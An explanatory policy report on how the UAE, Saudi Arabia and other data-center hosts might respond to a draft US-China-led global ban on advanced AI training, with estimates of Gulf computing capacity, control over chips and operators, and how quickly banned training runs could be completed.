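# Gulf states and other data-center hosts under a global ban on advanced AI training

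## What a global ban would forbid and why host states matter

A global ban on advanced AI training would be an international agreement to stop the computing work that produces the most capable artificial intelligence. The aim would be to delay superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. No such ban is in force as of early December 2026, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a detailed draft treaty, article by article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

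The United States and China would lead the ban, but many of the computers it would cover are in other countries. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and several other countries are building large data centers and filling them with chips that foreign companies design and foreign governments license for export. A country that contains such data centers is a host state, whoever owns the buildings. The company that runs a data center is its operator, and the customers who rent its computing capacity, or compute, are its tenants. If the two governments agreed to halt advanced AI training, would host states still allow it in their data centers, and how far could the chip suppliers stop them?

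### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions or more. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs text or other data through the model, measures how far the output is from what it should be, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the computer runs a user's question through the numbers without changing them. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP used to train the model.

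AI chips are processors that do huge amounts of this arithmetic in parallel. The common yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format and about twice that in a less precise 8-bit one. At half its top 8-bit speed, a single H100 would need about 32 years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros). Sixteen would need two years. Ten thousand would need a little over a day, and 100,000 under three hours, if they could maintain the same efficiency, which gets harder as the number of chips grows.

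The chips also have to sit close together, or at least share very fast connections. In training, each chip works on its own portion of the job and has to exchange results with the others before the next adjustment. On slow links, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Inference needs so much less of this traffic that, with the methods of 2025, Scher and colleagues think inspectors could confine a data center to inference by fitting it with slow network cables. Developers may get better at spreading one training run over distant sites, and the draft would restrict research on how to do that. For now, large training runs need thousands of chips in one place, which puts them within the reach of the host country's government.

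### What the MIRI draft would ban

Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge. The two would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that handles inspections. Other states would sign as parties. The council might later admit countries with "specific leverage over AI development", which could include a large host, but at the outset a Gulf signatory would be accepting rules that the United States and China control.

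The core of the draft is a set of numerical limits:

| Activity | Rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Training run above 10²² FLOP but under those bans | Allowed after a report to the technical body and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
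| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100s, in one place or networked together | Allowed only in a declared facility under monitoring |

The main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low by the industry's standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. Scher and colleagues set the limit low deliberately, because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous and because better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability roughly threefold each year. They call their figures guesses and would let the technical body propose changes.

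The limit is so low that, on the arithmetic above, a site with 100,000 H100s could break the ban in an afternoon and produce a model not much stronger than dozens already in circulation. Training a model well beyond the best existing systems would occupy the same site for far longer. Both runs count as banned training, which is any training above the agreed limit, but only the longer one is the kind the ban is meant to prevent.

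The registration rule has a much lower threshold of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, so practically every commercial AI data center would fall under it. Scher and colleagues picked 16 because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned level, and few private individuals own that many chips. Parties would have 120 days to locate such clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of locations, chip types and quantities, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could station people and cameras on site, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of declared jobs to check the declarations. Where inspectors could not get enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off but would remain their owners' property.

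The ban would still allow data centers to run existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT already in service. Developers could also keep building AI for particular uses, such as medicine or self-driving cars, and some of these projects could exceed the main limit under a special exemption. A host whose tenants mostly run finished models for users could therefore join and keep much of its business, provided it let the inspectors in.

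That concession rests on a judgment from August 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that merely running existing models could do much to speed the creation of superintelligence. That judgment now looks dated. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, pointed to companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. It wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the institute is right, a ban negotiated now might have to police inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues concede that this would take more invasive controls. It would also make joining more expensive for any country that depends on income from renting out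 compute.

### What the draft would do to states outside it

Under the draft, only states that have joined (parties) could own or operate AI chips in quantities that might contribute to superintelligence. Sales of AI chips, and of the equipment for making them, to non-parties would face a presumption of denial, meaning that officials would refuse them unless there was a strong case for approval. Even sales of advanced chips with no particular AI use would need authorization. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips inside party states over the internet, although Scher and colleagues mention that the parties could prohibit this too.

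If withholding chips did not work, the parties would turn to diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, and could then escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. Every party would promise to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against development in non-party states. As a reward for joining, states would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

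Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could use these tools to bring in nearly every country. The precedent they cite, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, gives this forecast mixed support. The treaty has 191 parties, so near-universal membership is possible. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea joined, left and built them. The nuclear order has survived these four failures, but if the view of superintelligence behind the MIRI draft is right, the world might not survive one such failure under an AI ban.

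### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, which would have to lead, are talking about AI, but not about a ban. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other of incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

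US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Bessent and the Chinese state news agency, reports that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

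Neither has agreed to slow development, and Trump has ruled out the kind of rule a ban would need. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Britain is the most active of the other governments. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt an AI compact at its Manchester summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he has named: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. None of them limits training. Even this compact would need American and Chinese assent, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*,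 a Greek summary of a Politico report from early December. A ban thus remains hypothetical, and any forecast of how host states would respond has to assume that Washington and Beijing first change their positions substantially.

### Would training simply move?

The standard objection to a ban is that training would move to whichever state was willing to host it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but enforced nothing on anyone else, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

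Those times are for developers elsewhere catching up on their own, and a willing host could shorten them. A company that could no longer train at home might bring its researchers, methods and existing models to a data center abroad, where it would start from the frontier instead of a few years behind it. Chinese organizations have already been able to get around US limits on which chips they can obtain by renting capacity in overseas data centers. The US Commerce Department has now added restrictions on that route, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

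Moving a whole AI developer to another country is harder than renting servers there. Scher and colleagues estimate that the people who matter most to frontier work probably number in the hundreds. Most of them have homes and families in countries that would be parties. The draft also covers work split across borders. In one of its examples, a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. The draft's research rules would require each of those countries that is a party to stop its own part of the work. Under the rule on training itself, each party is responsible for an "entity within its jurisdiction". A company that moved its legal seat, staff and computing to a non-party would probably escape that rule, and the parties would then have to rely on pressuring the host.

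The host's part in this can take three quite different forms.

A host state can refuse to join. Its position would then be clear, and the parties could cut off its supply of new chips at once. But the chips already in its data centers would keep running, and Scher and colleagues put the working life of an AI chip at a few years. A host that refuses to sign could still accept inspection. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. A host with political reasons not to sign a US-Chinese agreement could do something similar.

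A host could also join and cheat. It would keep its chip supply and its standing while hiding a cluster from the register or passing off a training run as something permitted. This would be riskier than refusing openly, since inspectors would already be in the country and the host would lose the benefits of membership if caught. But a cheat might exploit the draft's rule that a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. A host on good terms with either Washington or Beijing might hope that its friend would stall.

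A host can also join in good faith and fail to police its tenants. Under the draft, a state must not permit banned training by anyone in its jurisdiction, and must halt and report any that it discovers. But a government that rents out land and power may know little about what runs on the machines. A tenant could describe a training run as inference, or report a large run as several small ones. The useful response to such a host is to supply inspectors and monitoring equipment, whereas the response to deliberate cheating would be punishment. Outsiders may not be able to tell the two cases apart, because a ministry that never asks what its biggest tenant is doing looks the same from abroad whether it lacks engineers or prefers not to know. Much then depends on whether the operator, who can see the machines, answers to the host government or to someone else.

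## What the Gulf states have built, who controls it and what it could train

Most of the AI computing capacity that the Gulf states have announced does not exist yet. In late October 2026, the business news outlet EnterpriseAM cited figures from the property firm JLL showing that the Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt (GW) of data center capacity of all kinds, with 2.2 GW under construction and another 12 GW in planning. If a ban began tomorrow, only the running capacity would matter at first, and the rest would depend on chips that have yet to arrive.

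The industry measures data centers by electric power because power limits how many chips a building can run. Nvidia's GB300, the chip intended for Abu Dhabi's largest site, comes in racks of 72. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that one rack draws about 140 kilowatts, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. By that estimate, a megawatt (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) can power about 500 chips, and a gigawatt about half a million.

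### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE-US AI Campus is a plan for up to 5 GW of data centers on 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Everything after the first phase "remains on paper", according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). After Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers in March 2026, Emirati officials began to consider scattering the later phases across the country and putting some buildings underground, according to the Reuters sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned.

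The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were due by the end of 2026. In late November they were probably close to finished, but there was no firm evidence that they were running. In May the Emirati ambassador to the United States said that a first batch of advanced AI chips had reached the country, but he did not say how many or for which site (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). In August an executive of Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, said that installation was under way inside two enclosed buildings of 100 MW each and that he expected to hand capacity over to customers before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

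*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centers, still listed the site as having 0 MW running on 23 November. This is weak evidence that nothing was running, because the entry's newest satellite image is a year old. Epoch AI projected that both buildings would be operating on 1 December 2026, partly by comparing them with a similar Emirati data center in Ajman, which was more than a year late.

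The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE are further off. In the image from November 2025, Epoch AI found no clear sign of construction beyond the first two buildings. Its median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028, assuming eight more buildings go up at staggered intervals and take about a year and a half each. It estimates the capital cost at $37.9 billion. The Emirati AI minister said in January 2026 that the project would cost more than $30 billion, about 50% above the first forecast (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*).

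The UAE also has many older and smaller data centers. A trade directory, Baxtel's *United Arab Emirates (UAE) Data Center Market*, lists 52 facilities with 572 MW but does not make clear whether all of that is running. As a rough check, Emirati data centers consumed about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 340 MW, according to Wood Mackenzie figures cited by The National. These numbers include data centers without AI chips. Stargate UAE at full load would use almost three times as much electricity as all Emirati data centers together used in 2025.

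### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's program runs through one company, Humain, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched in May 2025 and chairs. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns 51% of it, and the oil company Saudi Aramco has owned the other 49% since 1 November 2026, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

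Humain already has some AI chips in service. Its cloud runs on Nvidia's B300, a close relative of the GB300, and serves Saudi government bodies and businesses, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*. A second system, with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, went live by the end of August. Humain did not say how much power either system uses when it announced them. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) reported that the company planned to open data centers in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW at first, so the capacity now in operation is probably in the tens of megawatts at most.

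In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for up to 84 MW of additional computing capacity, or about 27,000 Nvidia chips. The first 14 MW, some 6,000 B300 chips for Humain's own cloud, were to start arriving before the end of the year. The other 70 MW would use Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips from mid-2027, with 50 MW of that going to an unnamed American customer. The Vera Rubin deployment still needs final agreements, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

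Construction has also begun at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast, where Humain and the Saudi infrastructure company DataVolt are developing 100 MW of a planned 360 MW first phase. The Dutch cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of the 100 MW. Its share would open in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*. CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives 2028 as the facility's opening year.

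The largest Saudi project is also among the least certain. In November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data center that his AI company xAI would develop with Humain. The two companies signed a framework agreement, an outline for later contracts, according to Parvathy S in *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*. Humain, AMD and Cisco also plan up to 250 MW from 2027 as part of a venture that might reach 1 GW by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

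Humain's targets are well above what these projects would provide. It wants 1.7 GW in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026), and more than 6 GW by 2034. The Nvidia order, the first 100 MW at Oxagon, the AMD expansion and the whole xAI project add up to about 930 MW if none of them overlap and all arrive on time. Humain may have other projects that it has not announced. The money that the Saudi National Infrastructure Fund has committed to buying chips, which covers about 25 MW, is a better guide to what will soon exist.

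Qatar is more visible as an investor than as a builder. Its sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, has invested in the American AI developer Anthropic, according to EnterpriseAM. Qatar has also launched an Arabic-language AI model, but the country is less directly relevant than its two neighbors to where a banned training run could take place.

### Who controls what

A training run needs land, power, a building, chips, an operator to run the chips, a tenant who wants the result, and the software and methods for the model. In the Gulf, different parties often control these.

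Both governments firmly control land and power. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together. Two of them, Taqa and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company, are building a 1 GW gas-fired plant at Al Dhafra specifically for data centers. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has secured 211 plots of land (Oladimeji 2026, *Humain Acquires 211 Plots in Saudi Arabia for Data Center Development*). It has also negotiated for electricity with the energy minister and domestic power companies, according to Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. Either government could therefore stop any large training run on its territory by cutting the power. This would be a crude method, because every other customer in the building would lose power too. The government would also first have to know that the run was happening.

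The main buildings also belong to companies close to the state. G42 is paying to build Stargate UAE, and Khazna is developing the site. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. DataVolt will own and operate the site at Oxagon. A building's owner controls who enters and the cooling and power inside, but ownership does not come with a login to the machines.

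Ownership of the chips is less clear. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns those at Stargate UAE. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, the terms reported in May 2025 would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. G42's share would be 100,000 chips a year, about as many as the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold. In Saudi Arabia, Humain is buying chips for its own cloud with help from the state infrastructure fund, while Nebius is to install its own Nvidia systems at Oxagon. Whoever owns them, the chips are American and came with US government permission.

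The operator of the machines matters most for starting a training run. Its engineers hold the administrator accounts, decide which jobs run on which chips, and can see at least how heavily each chip is working. G42 said in May 2025 that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the Stargate UAE data center, according to ComSoc Techblog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). OpenAI is also the tenant. If that arrangement holds, the two American companies could start a training run in Abu Dhabi without technical help from Emirati officials.

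The UAE could not easily use Stargate UAE for a banned training run against Washington's wishes. If the United States joined the treaty MIRI has drafted, it would have to stop OpenAI and Oracle from doing banned training in Abu Dhabi, just as it would in Texas. For a banned run to happen, the companies would have to break American law or move their legal seat out of the United States, or the Emirati government would have to push them out and run the site with its own people. A takeover would be visible at once. G42 would still have the buildings and perhaps legal title to the chips, but it would have lost its main customer and its most experienced operators.

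In the case of Humain's cloud, by contrast, the Saudi state controls the land, power and buildings through companies and ministries, and a company it owns buys and runs the chips. The government could order a training run on those machines without persuading or expelling anyone. The closest Emirati equivalent is Core42, a G42 subsidiary that rents out computing power from its own chips. Core42 and Humain's cloud are much smaller than the planned flagship sites, but they are where a host government could act alone.

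At Oxagon, the chain of responsibility is longer. DataVolt will operate the building, Nebius will have its own chips inside it, and Nebius rents computing to customers around the world. If an inspector asked the Saudi government what was running there, the government might have to ask Humain or DataVolt, which would have to ask Nebius. Nebius might know only that a customer had rented several thousand chips for three months. The same problem could arise with the unnamed American customer for 50 MW of Vera Rubin chips, depending on whether Humain or the customer runs the machines. The xAI project is at the framework agreement stage, which is too early to settle who would operate what.

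As a general rule, whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it, according to Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM. Governments sometimes agree to give up that control. Estonia keeps copies of its core databases in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval, and Emirati officials have shown interest in similar "digital embassies" for their own data. The arrangement makes sense for tax records and land registers, but a host state that granted the same immunity to a foreign tenant with thousands of AI chips would be giving up its right to make the inspections a ban would require.

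Tenants bring their own models to the campus, and OpenAI owns the ones it runs there. G42 was in talks about the campus with other American companies, including Google and Microsoft, in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). To serve users from Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to load a copy of its model onto machines there, so someone who took over the site might be able to extract it unless OpenAI had protected it well. That would give them a starting point for further training, but not the methods OpenAI used to make the model.

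### How long a banned run would take

The time a training run needs follows from a simple formula:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. A reasonable figure for a well-run large site is 40%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Estimates for Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, imply that a GB300 has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Epoch AI projects that the site's first 200 MW will match 253,000 H100s, and TrendForce estimates that the same 200 MW will hold about 100,000 GB300s. Each GB300 would then be worth about 2.5 H100s, and an H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

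A site with 35,000 of these chips would need about 68 MW. The US Commerce Department approved that number for G42 and for Humain in November 2025, according to *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). Multiplying 35,000 chips by 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and by 0.4 gives 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the 86,400 seconds in a day. The site would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours.

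Matching a leading model takes much longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, one of the strongest models of that summer. The same 35,000 chips would need about 165 days for a run of that size. The table below repeats the calculation for other numbers of chips, assuming the B300 is as fast as the GB300.

| Chips | Time to pass 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's limit) | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) |
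|---|---|---|
| Two racks, 144 GB300s | 80 days | 110 years |
| First part of Humain's October order, about 6,000 B300s | 2 days | 2.6 years |
| One approval from November 2025, 35,000 GB300s | 8 hours | 165 days |
| First 200 MW of Stargate UAE, about 100,000 GB300s | Under 3 hours | 58 days |
| All of Stargate UAE, equal to about 2 million H100s | 21 minutes | 7 days |

About 130 GB300s, which fit in two racks, could pass the limit in 90 days. The racks would draw about 280 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of what Emirati data centers use on average, and would fit in almost any commercial server room. They would reach the draft's lower limit for further training of an existing model, 10²³ FLOP, in about eight days. Nobody could find such an installation by looking for power lines or cooling towers. But a single rack is worth about 180 H100s, more than ten times the draft's threshold for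 registration. If inspectors knew where every rack was, they would not need to spot a small run from outside.

Training a model that matches the frontier takes something like a flagship site. With 6,000 chips, Humain's cloud would need until the middle of 2029 to train a copy of Grok 4, and many of the chips might have worn out by then. A host with 35,000 chips could do it in half a year, but only by giving the whole cluster to that one job. Stargate UAE is the site that could do it comfortably, but American companies are to run its machines. So a Gulf government acting alone could easily break the ban, but it would struggle to train the kind of model the ban is meant to prevent.

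Lower-precision training and better methods could both shorten these times. Training in the less precise 8-bit format at half of peak speed, as assumed for the H100 figures in the first section, would make every run in the table two and a half times faster. The 35,000 chips would then need 66 days for a run the size of Grok 4. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to match a given model threefold each year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so by December 2026 the best-informed developers might need only about a fifth as much computation to match it. That would take 35 days on the same chips, even without the switch to 8-bit. Only a team that knows the newer methods would get this second speed-up, and the leading companies leave many of those methods unpublished.

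In practice, these training times would probably be longer. The formula covers a single successful run, but developers run many smaller experiments first and sometimes have to abandon a large run partway. Grok 4 was also the frontier model of mid-2025, and later runs could be much larger. In late 2025, Epoch AI wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that, if trends held, the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s or their equivalent, more than the whole of Stargate UAE would have in 2028. A ban would change this comparison. If American and Chinese developers stopped, the frontier would stay roughly where it was when they signed, and a Gulf site that would otherwise have been falling behind could catch up.

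The National notes that the Emirati plan to spread the later phases over several locations would make large training runs somewhat harder. But a single 200 MW site could still repeat Grok 4's training run in two months, so spreading them out would rule out frontier training only if each site were much smaller than the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi.

### Whether local teams could run it

These times assume competent staff. Over 165 days, some of the 35,000 chips would fail, and engineers would have to restart the training from saved copies without losing much work. Researchers would also have to assemble trillions of words of suitable data, choose the model's design, and notice quickly if the training began to go wrong. It is less certain how much of this work Gulf teams could do without foreign staff.

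The Gulf states could train a model above the draft's limit, and an Emirati team has already done so. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion adjustable numbers. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using computers rented from Amazon. Training takes about six operations per adjustable number for each token, so the run took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the limit. The same run would take about 30 hours on 35,000 GB300s.

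Emirati officials cite two newer models as proof of national ability. Cabral mentions Jais, an Arabic-language model from Core42, and K2 Think, a reasoning model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Both are real achievements, but they drew on foreign work. The American chip company Cerebras helped to develop Jais, and the first version of K2 Think, in 2025, was a refinement of a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Saudi Arabia has Humain Chat, which works in Arabic and English. None of these models was among the world's strongest when it was released.

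Running the machines is probably not the main obstacle, at least in the UAE. Khazna has about 30 data centers in service, and Core42 operates AI chips in several countries, including at a site in New York State that it is expanding from 18 to 60 MW. These companies know how to keep a large cluster powered, cooled and busy, but they have not shown that they can train a frontier model. Even with Grok 4 as the benchmark, that would take some 130 times the training compute used for Falcon 180B.

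Both states could fill part of this gap by hiring, since they can afford almost anyone. But most of the few hundred people who matter most to frontier work live in countries that the draft would require to stop them from taking part. To get a frontier model under a ban, a Gulf government would therefore need some of these people to emigrate and defy their own governments, or it would need its own researchers to rediscover the unpublished methods. Local teams might eventually rediscover them, particularly with 35,000 chips to experiment on, but their first attempt would probably take much longer than 165 days.

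## Would they host banned training for profit?

The commercial case for defection is that a ban would create customers with nowhere else to go. It rests on four premises:

1. After a ban, some developers would still want to train large models and could not do so at home.
2. A host state has enough chips for them.
3. They would pay well above the normal rent.
4. The extra money would exceed what the host could expect to lose by taking it.

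The Gulf states will probably have enough chips, since a competent team could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about 165 days with 35,000 GB300s. It is much less clear who the customers would be, what they would pay and how much the hosts would be likely to lose.

### Who would want to rent

American developers have the most money, but if the United States joined the ban, it would bind them in the Gulf as well as at home. American courts can reach their offices, most of their staff and much of their revenue. Even their lawful work in the Gulf depends on the US government. Eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can equip their Emirati sites without individual export licenses only because of a rule the government published in July 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026).

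Secrecy would also be hard for these companies. More than 1,000 employees of major AI firms signed a petition in July calling for a mechanism to slow development, according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said "it is a good time to slow down", though a chief executive can easily say that and do something else. A company with many worried employees would struggle to hide a frontier training run from all of them.

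Chinese companies could pay too, and some already rent computing abroad. But if Beijing helped lead the ban, they would need it to ignore the violation. A host that took them might gain a protector on the treaty's Executive Council, but they would also be the customers most likely to anger Washington. The Biden administration effectively barred shipments of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE in late 2023 because of their links with Chinese firms, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, an analysis from the European Council on Foreign Relations. The Trump administration reopened the trade on the assurance that the chips would not go to China.

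A ban would also leave some very capable researchers without the work they most want to do, and a few might found a company in a country that had stayed out. Investors have backed such people on reputation alone. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months, with no product. A similar company could work openly in a non-party state, but it would have trouble raising money. Investors in party states would risk prosecution, and the company probably couldn't sell its model there, so its most likely backers would be the Gulf's own sovereign funds. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has already invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But if an Emirati fund gives a start-up the money to rent Emirati chips, the rent only returns the country's own money, and the country earns nothing until the model brings in revenue.

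Renting to the host's own laboratories would not be profitable for the country either. They could train openly with their government's approval, but rent that Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute paid to Core42 would only move Emirati money from one account to another. A government might still want its own frontier model for reasons other than rent.

Some tenants might try to hide a banned run from the host too. They would offer the ordinary price, because offering twice the going rate would make the operator suspicious. The host would then carry the risk of a banned run without earning a premium, so a government that cared only about money would have good reason to find out what its tenants were doing.

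None of these tenants fits the profit argument well. Those that could pay a large premium would have to hide from their own governments, and most of those that could work openly would need the host to pay. The most plausible exception is an established developer that gave up its home market and moved to the Gulf with its cash, models and key staff. One such company would be enough for the argument to hold, so the case is worth calculating.

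### What lawful customers would pay instead

Hosts could still rent out their data centers for inference, which would stay lawful. By breaking the ban, they would gain only the extra amount that a tenant doing banned training would pay over a lawful one.

Lawful tenants are currently bidding high. Nebius, the Dutch company that plans to rent space at Oxagon, raised its on-demand price for a B300 chip from $7.85 to $9.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. By 28 November the implied market price was $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). But *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, from the comparison site GPUTable, has listed the similar GB300 at $4.31.

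Estimates of how fast rents are rising also differ widely. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using figures from Ornn Data, put the 2026 increase for the slightly older B200 at 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Another data firm, Silicon Data, put the same chip's rent at just under $5 in January and between $5.50 and $5.80 in early August, according to the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Both show rents rising, even for old chips that would normally be getting cheaper.

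A ban could reverse this. Chips in the United States and China that now train models would become available for inference, and rents would fall unless demand for inference grew enough to absorb them. Matt Swalley, an executive at the data storage company Vdura, told Khaleej Times that he expects inference to make up 90% of AI work by 2030. If he is right, a ban then would free relatively few chips. But his company sells storage for inference, so he has a commercial interest in that forecast. A ban in 2027 would also free more chips, because training would still use a larger share of them.

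Gulf companies are courting lawful customers who have trouble building at home. According to a Gallup poll cited in the Arab Gulf States Institute's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, 70% of Americans oppose having an AI data center in their area. In polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Power is also scarce in many places. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are presenting themselves as the place for projects that American towns reject or American grids cannot power.

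Gulf states promote their cheap energy and their governments' ability to arrange everything at once. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told a Riyadh conference that about 14 GW of power had been set aside at the company's site and that the energy ministry had helped speed up land allocation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *رئيس «هيوماين»: السعودية تمتلك مقومات بناء بنية تحتية عالمية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. In April 2026 a Deutsche Bank analyst ranked Saudi Arabia and the UAE third and fourth in the world for data center development, behind Virginia and Texas, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*. Marks writes in *The Landlord Question* that Saudi Arabia is considering a state-run exchange for computing capacity that would let it influence long-term prices, much as OPEC does for oil.

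The Gulf's willingness to host data centers that American communities reject is weak evidence that it would host banned training. People in Georgia who vote against a data center worry about their own power bills, water and landscape, and few of them mind if it goes to Abu Dhabi. The US government has approved the chip exports, and the work is legal in both the US and the UAE. But the most powerful governments in the world would object to a banned training run wherever it happened.

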